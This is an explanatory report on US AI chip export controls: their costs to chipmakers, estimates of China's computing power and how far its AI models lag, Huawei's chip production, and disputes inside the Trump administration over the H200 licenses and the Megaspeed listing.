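AMD's losses were of similar size relative to its revenue. After the government restricted sales of its MI308 chip to China, AMD recorded about $800 million in charges in the quarter to June 2025, or about 10 percent of that quarter's revenue. It expected to lose $1.5 billion in sales that year, about 4 percent of its eventual revenue of $34.6 billion. AMD recovered more of its charges than Nvidia did. In the last quarter of 2025, it reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China and reversed about $360 million of the charges.

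Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, earned about 30 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue in China. In October 2025 it told investors that extending Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies would reduce its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million, or roughly 2 percent of its annual sales. BIS suspended the change the next month, and most of the expected loss didn't happen. Adding up such warnings would therefore exaggerate what the controls have cost.

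### The cost of waiting

Companies rarely publish what they spend on compliance, but delays are easier to see. Nvidia received a license in February 2026 to export small amounts of H200 chips to China. When it filed its annual report later that month, it had earned nothing from the license and did not know whether China would allow the chips in.

When H200 sales rose in the autumn, Nvidia was already shipping Rubin, a chip two generations newer. Delays cost chipmakers money because a chip loses value when a better one appears. The H200 kept its value better than most because Chinese buyers had few alternatives.

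### What do share prices show?

Economists estimate the cost to shareholders with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement they would otherwise have expected:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices, then add up the abnormal returns over several days.

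Nvidia's H20 announcement shows why the adjustment matters. Its shares fell 6.9 percent on April 16, 2025, the day after it disclosed the license requirement. But the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.2 percent the same day, amid worries about tariffs. If α is close to zero and Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the market, the market accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the fall and the company's own news for the other 2.5. Nvidia was then worth about $2.7 trillion, so 2.5 percent was nearly $70 billion. That is many times the H20 charge, so investors probably also expected weaker sales in later years. This estimate is rough, because one day's trading is noisy and Nvidia is large enough to move the index.

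*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts, is the main study covering many companies. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with similar companies that had no such customers. The affected suppliers' shares lost about 2.5 percent on average, or $857 million per company, and about $130 billion in total. An earlier version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found no abnormal returns in the ten days before BIS listed a customer, which makes it more likely that the listing caused the fall.

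Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' profitability, employment and bank borrowing fell. Some also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, so they lost sales that the government had not banned.

In a newer paper, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that American mutual funds with more money in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns. Neither paper examines AI companies separately, and Nvidia's experience may differ because it found other customers easily.

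An event study measures investors' expectations, which can be wrong. The $130 billion is a change in market value, not cash that the suppliers lost, and some of it may have gone to foreign competitors' shareholders. The method also can't measure the value of any security the controls provided.

Share prices are a poor measure of what export controls cost a company when several pieces of news arrive together. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8 percent around its announcement on December 4, 2026 that its quarterly report would be late, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). The announcement combined weak internal controls, an investigation of Huang and possible export violations, and it is impossible to tell from the share price alone how much of the fall each caused.

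### Anthropic's 19 days without Fable

Anthropic has no publicly traded shares, so there is no daily share price to study. Its Fable 5 model was offline from the evening of June 12, 2026 until July 1, about 5 percent of a year. For a model with $10 billion in annual sales, an interruption that long would cost at most about $520 million. Anthropic's actual loss was probably much smaller, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, few customers could have come to depend on it, and the order did not cover the company's older models. Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure.

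The best-documented harm to a customer is Legion LegalTech's. Its lawsuit shows that a customer can lose a tool through no fault of its own, but one case isn't enough to tell whether customers in general trust Anthropic less. A cautious customer might keep a second supplier ready, and Anthropic would then lose some business even if no customer left. Anthropic also bears the costs of the stricter safeguards and the computing power it promised government testers.

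The order's effect on Anthropic's value is harder to establish. In February 2026, four months before the order, investors valued the company at $380 billion, and its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. A later valuation would reflect its fast growth and new models as well as the order. No published evidence appears to isolate the order's effect on the price or timing of Anthropic's planned public share sale.

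Selling shares to the public makes another withdrawal riskier for Anthropic. A company making such a sale must describe its material risks in a registration statement. If the statement contains a material error or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic therefore has good reason to explain that Commerce can restrict a model by private letter, effective the same day, and to disclose any important commitments it made to get Fable back.

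### What must listed companies tell investors?

American listed companies must describe their material risks in annual reports, update them each quarter, and discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results. Some events, including certain material write-downs, require a separate report within four business days. Nvidia disclosed the H20 requirement on April 15, 2025, the fourth business day after the government told it. Companies often have to disclose a large loss that follows from an is-informed letter, even though the letter itself may be private.

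Securities law does not require a company to disclose every important fact immediately. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can. The federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia is based, has allowed claims against companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already happened. A chipmaker could face such a claim if it warned that customers might divert its products when it knew that some already had.

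Shareholders have sued Nvidia over its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. The Associated Press reported one suit on November 10, 2026, in *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled*. The proposed class covers people who bought Nvidia securities between December 19, 2024 and November 12, 2026, the day Huang resigned as chief executive, according to *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (Levine, 2026). No court has yet approved the class. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* reports that another investor accuses directors and executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs.

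To win damages for fraud, investors must show that Nvidia made a materially misleading statement, that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Lawyers often use event studies to prove the last point. The cases could take years. A court did not approve a 2018 suit over Nvidia's sales to cryptocurrency miners as a class action until March 2026.

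Nvidia's independent directors are also investigating whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive broke the law or company policy. Since starting on November 8, they have expanded the investigation to include possible export violations and former sales chief Ajay Puri's relationship with a former Super Micro sales leader, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*.

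Nvidia has found *material weaknesses* in its controls over financial reporting, which are flaws that create a reasonable possibility of a significant error in its accounts. Senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required, and staff had not escalated some hotline complaints. Nvidia withdrew its earlier assurances about these controls for fiscal 2026 and the next two quarters, and investors can no longer rely on its auditor's opinion on them, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

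Nvidia is checking whether some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan followed US rules and whether they affect its accounts. A material weakness doesn't mean that the revenue figures are wrong, but if Nvidia finds violations, it could owe fines and face stronger claims from shareholders.

### Do lost sales weaken American research?

Nvidia's spending gives little support to the claim that lost Chinese sales have held back its research. *NVIDIA Corporation — Consolidated Financial Statements* lists research and development costs of $8.7 billion in fiscal 2024, $12.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026. Spending rose 43 percent in fiscal 2026, the year of the H20 charge. Nvidia reported spending of $6.3 billion in the quarter to April 2026, up 58 percent from a year earlier.

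Nvidia's research spending grew over those three fiscal years, but revenue grew faster, so research fell from 14 to 9 percent of revenue. The company also had plenty of cash left over. In the quarter to October 2026 it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, about one and a half times its research spending for all of fiscal 2026.

Supply limits weaken the claim further. In August 2026, Nvidia forecast 70 percent growth for its next fiscal year, and Huang said demand was higher than the company could meet. "Our entire supply chain is challenged," he said, according to Fortune (2026). When factories are full, each new chip made for China replaces one Nvidia could sell elsewhere, so losing the Chinese order costs it little. Losing the order costs more when the chips are already made and have few other buyers, like the H20s Nvidia wrote off. If demand from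 American data centers fell, Chinese sales would become much more valuable.

AMD also raised its research spending in 2025, from about $6.5 billion to $8.1 billion, despite the MI308 restriction. The argument that lost sales reduce research is stronger for Applied Materials, which spends about 13 percent of its revenue on research. If it cut research in proportion to lost sales, losing $600 million in revenue would reduce its research budget by about $76 million, and losing all its Chinese sales would reduce it by more than $1 billion, or nearly a third. It also could not replace those customers as easily as Nvidia has.

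## Have the chip controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but nobody can say by how many months. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year on most measures. Chinese chipmakers are quickly gaining customers at home, but Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

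### How much computing power does China have?

Researchers usually measure computing power in *H100-equivalents*. They divide a chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip with the same TPP as the H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives these estimates:

| How Chinese companies get the chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
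|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Renting abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because it is based on companies' sales data. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents despite their fast memory. It excludes the H200s that Nvidia shipped in 2026, which would add from about 90,000 to more than 600,000, depending on which shipment report is right.

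ChinaTalk estimated smuggled and rented chips by running a simulation 200,000 times, each time picking a random value for every unknown from a plausible range. The results depend heavily on the ranges chosen. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the smuggled total through 2025 higher, at 660,000.

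Rented chips are the largest category, and their number is the least certain. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips amount to about 34,000 H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, so Chinese companies could be renting far more than ChinaTalk found.

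Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, so the November 2026 rule on rented chips could affect training as well as customer service. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because data takes time to travel. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run have to be close to each other but the developer can be far away.

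A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, also arrived at about 2.8 million, by working backward from the computing power that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors didn't compare numbers beforehand, but Corvino admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Another rough check comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the first article, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, excluding rented ones.

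China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on what one counts. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's total, which adds rented chips, is 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

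China's chips are also less concentrated. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability. American models have led the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

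Later estimates differ on how far behind Chinese models are. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report on models whose weights anyone can download. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. He blamed export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's answers).

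Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by just 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Chinese models could still be several months behind. If the best models improve by only a few percent on a test in half a year, a model half a year behind will score only a few percent lower.

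The gap also depends on the skill being measured. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model was comparable to the best American ones, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that some analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. Days later, British and American government testers published their findings on its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). That result matters more than a general index to officials worried about cyberattacks.

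In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that researchers can measure the lag differently even on a single test. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 the previous December and 153 in February. The Chinese model is seven months behind the first and five months behind the second, and either figure is defensible. All these comparisons also leave out models that American companies haven't released.

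### Why is the gap in models so much smaller?

Training one good model takes only a small part of a country's computing power. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, which is about what all the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate would provide in one hour. Newer models need much more, and developers also run many experiments before the final training run, but a Chinese company can keep up for a while by concentrating its chips on a few models.

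The other reason is that computing power grows so quickly that even a large gap amounts to a fairly short delay. If both countries' computing power grows at the same rate, then:

delay in years = log(size of the gap) ÷ log(growth per year)

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if China has one-seventh as much computing power as the United States, it would reach any given American level about two years later (log 7 ÷ log 2.5 = 2.1). If better methods also let developers get the same result each year with a third of the computing power needed the year before, useful computing power grows 7.5-fold a year and the delay shrinks to just under 12 months (log 7 ÷ log 7.5 = 0.97).

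If the assumed threefold improvement is right, a lag of seven or eight months is not surprising. Chinese developers can shorten the delay further by copying published methods and by distillation. The formula also assumes that China's share of the world's chips stays the same, and the delay grows if it falls.

A company short of chips may have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments, even if its best model's test scores don't suffer. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though lower prices in China probably explain some of the gap.

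Chinese developers have themselves said that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In its technical report on V3.2, a model released in December 2025, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the use of less computing power in training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

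A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Huawei sells the replacement chips, so it has an interest in saying this. The developers who have to use those chips are more reliable sources, although a shortage also gives them an excuse for falling behind.

### How good are Chinese chips, and how many can China make?

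Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) compares the two companies:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillion operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |

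Huawei's Ascend 950 processes 8-bit numbers about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* says Chinese chipmakers are five to ten years behind. Huawei compares better on price. Epoch AI assumes the best version of the Ascend 950 will cost about $20,000, half as much as Nvidia's B300, and that version has half the B300's memory bandwidth.

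Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't get a training run to finish. DeepSeek later optimized V4 for Ascend, and Reuters reported that the chips were used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" can mean either the expensive first stage or the lighter work that follows, and that Huawei didn't say which.

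**Memory.** The main limit on Huawei's AI chip production is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit next to the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, another 750,000 use a slower type of memory, and only 240,000 have Chinese HBM. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, even though China's main memory maker, CXMT, is expanding rapidly.

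Export controls prevent SMIC, Huawei's foundry, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. Its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

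SMIC's factories could still make more processors than Huawei has memory for. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 wafers, less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. Huawei had also stockpiled 2.9 million processors made by Taiwan's TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That stockpile accounted for some of Huawei's earlier growth, so its output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

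Chinese chipmakers have gained market share faster than they have caught up in technology. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 percent of China's market for AI data center chips and Huawei had 28 percent, according to IDC data reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier (China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026)). Huawei shipped 572,000, 86 percent more than a year earlier, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). These shares count chips, so a weak chip counts as much as a strong one. Nvidia still leads in chips for training the best models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

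### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants" (ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026)). The argument is that a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise, and that these customers fund better chips and report problems that help Huawei fix its software.

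China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and a second in 2019 with about 204 billion, together roughly $50 billion. Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. In 2023 a Huawei phone with a 7-nanometer processor from SMIC surprised U.S. officials. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats the phone as the most dramatic sign that they had underestimated China. But TechInsights had found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in July 2022, before the AI chip controls began, so the controls can't have caused SMIC's advance to 7 nanometers.

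The United States was already restricting Chinese technology companies before 2022, though. It put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and those restrictions may have motivated some of the spending.

The effort grew after 2022. In 2024 China created a third chip fund of 344 billion yuan, about as large as the first two combined, and it has since pushed data centers to use Chinese chips. Chinese companies still preferred Nvidia when they could get it. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Chinese customers legally received around a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's sales rose sharply after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. That timing supports Huang's argument, but Beijing also began discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips that year, so it is unclear from the sales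 figures which government had more effect.

The argument also treats different controls as one policy. Restricting Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, while restricting memory and manufacturing equipment limits how many Huawei can make. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues that Huawei already can't meet demand and that Beijing will create customers for it anyway, so selling American chips to China would do little to slow Huawei. This is convincing for the next two or three years, but less so over a longer period, because Huawei can use profits from captive customers to build new factories.

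A CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) found that toolmakers in third countries had used American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to win Chinese customers. When that happens, China still gets the equipment and an American company loses the sale.

Researchers could better separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy by comparing AI chips with simpler chips that the United States never restricted. If Chinese companies gained market share equally fast in both, Beijing's subsidies would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also track what individual Chinese companies ordered before and after each rule. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests that Chinese policy matters, since removing a restriction didn't bring the old market back. But Beijing might have welcomed the chips if Washington had never shown that it could cut them off.

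### What would China have without the controls?

A simple comparison of Chinese AI before and after the controls began in October 2022 would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and set off a worldwide rush to buy AI chips. American companies also had far more money to spend, so China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even with free access to Nvidia's chips. Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

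Chinese companies' purchases when they could still get nearly the best chips give a rough estimate of the controls' effect. The A800 and H800 were legal for most of Nvidia's fiscal 2024, when Chinese customers provided 17 percent of its revenue by billing address, or 20 percent by headquarters. The same share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 3.4 million to 4 million, while ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million from all sources. On this calculation, the controls reduced China's computing power by about 18 to 30 percent, and the United States would still have been well ahead without them. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because revenue also includes graphics cards, some Chinese companies were stockpiling, and others might have bought far more without limits.

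The evidence that the controls made advanced chips scarce in China is much better than the evidence that they slowed Chinese AI. Chinese companies pay smugglers' prices for chips and rent computing power abroad, and their engineers describe shortages. The scarcity probably slowed the training and sale of Chinese models. No one knows how many months it added to China's lag behind the United States, because researchers can't observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

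The controls may also have been slow to affect Chinese AI. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until October 2023 and have since relied on stockpiled chips and memory. The stockpiles are now running out, and the rule on rented chips took effect in November 2026. If computing power matters as much as supporters of the controls believe, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027, unless Beijing allows in large numbers of H200s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

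## Who in Washington decides on AI exports, and why do they disagree?

The president has final authority over AI exports, but the Commerce Department makes most of the decisions and can delay those it opposes. In 2026 other departments pressed Commerce for tighter controls in two disputes, one over licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip and the other over Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. Fear of a trade fight with China explains the Megaspeed dispute better than departmental duty or personal rivalry. Too little is public about the H200 dispute to explain it with confidence.

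### What each department wants

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the president power over exports, which the Commerce Secretary exercises on the president's behalf. Other departments vote or advise on decisions, and each has other responsibilities that can affect its view.

| Body | Part in AI export decisions | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Writes the rules, issues licenses and leads the Entity List committee | Helping American companies sell abroad |
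| State | Reviews licenses and votes on listings | Relations with China and with allies |
| Defense | Reviews licenses and votes on listings | Keeping a military lead over China |
| Energy | Reviews licenses and votes on listings | Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Treasury | Joins decisions on some listings | Sanctions and economic talks with China |
| National Security Council | Coordinates the departments for the president | Getting them to follow one policy |

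Commerce both restricts exports, through BIS, and promotes them, through the International Trade Administration, and these two jobs can conflict. Both agencies answer to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose program at a G20 summit in September 2026 included on-stage conversations with the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI. According to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), Commerce holds many of the administration's most important powers over AI, while one source called the White House science office a shop of "thinkers" without regulatory authority. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), written as David Sacks was stepping back from daily work, listed Lutnick first among the officials leading AI policy.

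Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became the leading advocate of tighter chip controls, even though he also negotiates with Beijing, a role that might seem to favor a softer line. In July 2026, he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer spoke for more than an hour with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng about rare earths, farm products and future trade deals, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026).

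The State Department and the National Security Council are less independent of each other than the table suggests. Marco Rubio is both Secretary of State and national security adviser, so when they take the same side, it may reflect his judgment alone.

### State holds out on the H200

President Trump had announced the H200 sales in December 2025, so the Commerce and State Departments were arguing mainly about terms. By early February 2026, Commerce had finished its analysis, but State wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security. Tanna and Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, attribute this account to the Financial Times and note that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Chinese customers were reportedly waiting to order until they knew the terms.

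A department normally has 30 days to respond to a license application, but nearly two months had passed since Trump's announcement. The State Department had therefore probably objected formally, or the 30-day count had paused.

There appears to be no public account of what Defense asked for. Reuters named it only as one of the departments that had to review the applications. Defense may have supported State, proposed its own terms or raised no objection. Energy's position is also unknown.

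State slowed the sales, but by May BIS had approved exports of hundreds of thousands of chips. The condition that Chinese buyers accept inspections may have been one of State's terms, though no source links it to State.

### "Commerce has the pen"

The Megaspeed dispute was about the Entity List, which is controlled by a committee of federal departments. Axios reported that Commerce leads the committee, with State, Defense and Energy as members and Treasury taking part when appropriate. Under the export regulations, a majority of the committee can add a name to the list, and members must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal. But a listing has no effect until Commerce publishes it.

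Bessent said that Treasury, Defense, State and the Trade Representative had backed listing Megaspeed for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). The Trade Representative has no vote on the committee. If Treasury had a vote, then Treasury, Defense and State made a majority of the five members. If it did not, Defense and State were one vote short of a majority of the remaining four, and the outcome depended on Energy, which Bessent did not mention.

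It is unclear whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed. Even a vote to list the company might not have been enough, since BIS left more than 100 Chinese companies off the list after the same process had approved adding them. Bessent described the problem on CNBC by saying that Commerce "has the pen."

### The Situation Room meeting

On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, senior officials met in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked Lutnick why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a source told Axios. Lutnick reportedly answered that he did not know and would look into it.

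One source found that answer implausible because Lutnick had already received a memo that Rubio had drafted about Megaspeed. Axios reported that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce to act since the fall of 2025. When they raised Megaspeed with BIS head Jeffrey Kessler, he told them it was "a decision for the secretary."

Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) summarizes a second Axios story, based on six senior sources, about what happened next. Rubio, Greer and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were also in the room, and everyone else backed Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but said quietly, "I need to check with the president." The others feared another delay, so someone proposed seeing Trump at once.

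In the Oval Office that afternoon, Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions. Musk was not a neutral adviser, because his companies compete with Chinese AI developers. Lutnick warned of a trade fight with Beijing, and the others replied that China was already behaving as if it were in one. Trump told them to go ahead. Lutnick suggested coming back with alternatives, but his colleagues said the matter was settled.

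Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer told Axios that the report of the confrontation was "false" and that the two secretaries never had that exchange. She had no immediate comment on the rest of the second story.

Bessent's public criticism of Commerce confirms the disagreement but not the exchange. The details come from unnamed officials, many of whom seem to have opposed Lutnick. Mollman (2026) reported in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that a White House official has since said Trump "maintains complete confidence" in Lutnick.

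### The rule that Commerce published but did not write

Ten days after the meeting, BIS released the rule on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Neither normally drafts export regulations, and agencies rarely say publicly that another part of government wrote their rules.

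Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thought the wording suggested that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). That is the natural reading, though Treasury may also have wanted the credit. The attribution probably doesn't affect the rule's legal force, because BIS issued the rule and the president can direct BIS. In practice, though, a reluctant Commerce Department would have many chances to apply the rule loosely, because it still interprets the rule and receives the license applications.

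Trump then distanced himself from the decision. On November 16, as he left for Asia, he told reporters that acting could cause "a blow-up with China" and that he understood "both sides." He said, "I'll make a decision," although he had reportedly made it on November 5 and the rule was already public. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* quotes him as saying that one camp wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other wanted "a blowup."

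Bessent's side won the policy dispute. The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS listed Megaspeed on November 23. Bessent had also said repeatedly that Nvidia's next chief executive should come from outside the company, but Trump thought bringing back Jensen Huang "certainly isn't a bad idea," and the board reinstated Huang on the day of the Megaspeed listing.

### Why did they disagree?

Departments' duties explain little of the Megaspeed dispute. Treasury and the Trade Representative had the most to lose if talks with Beijing broke down, yet both wanted the listing. Commerce resisted it, although its own bureau, BIS, is responsible for enforcing export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick does not seem reluctant to use controls in general. In June he signed the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, less than a day after Amazon raised the alarm. That letter applied to an American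 company and did little to provoke Beijing.

Bessent and Lutnick have been personal rivals since late 2024, when both wanted to be Treasury Secretary. Waldvogel and colleagues report that the two men spent about two weeks lobbying Trump for the post. Their rivalry may explain why the dispute became so public, but not why Hegseth, Rubio and Greer took Bessent's side.

Senator Andy Kim said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified that Commerce gave him direct access to shape export rules before it issued them. Kim said Teter also shared drafts with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but BIS doesn't have to invite public comment before a rule takes effect, so private access gives one company a say that its critics lack.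 A Chinese buyer who sees a draft can also stock up before the rule applies. Kim's account doesn't show that Lutnick protected Megaspeed for Nvidia's sake.

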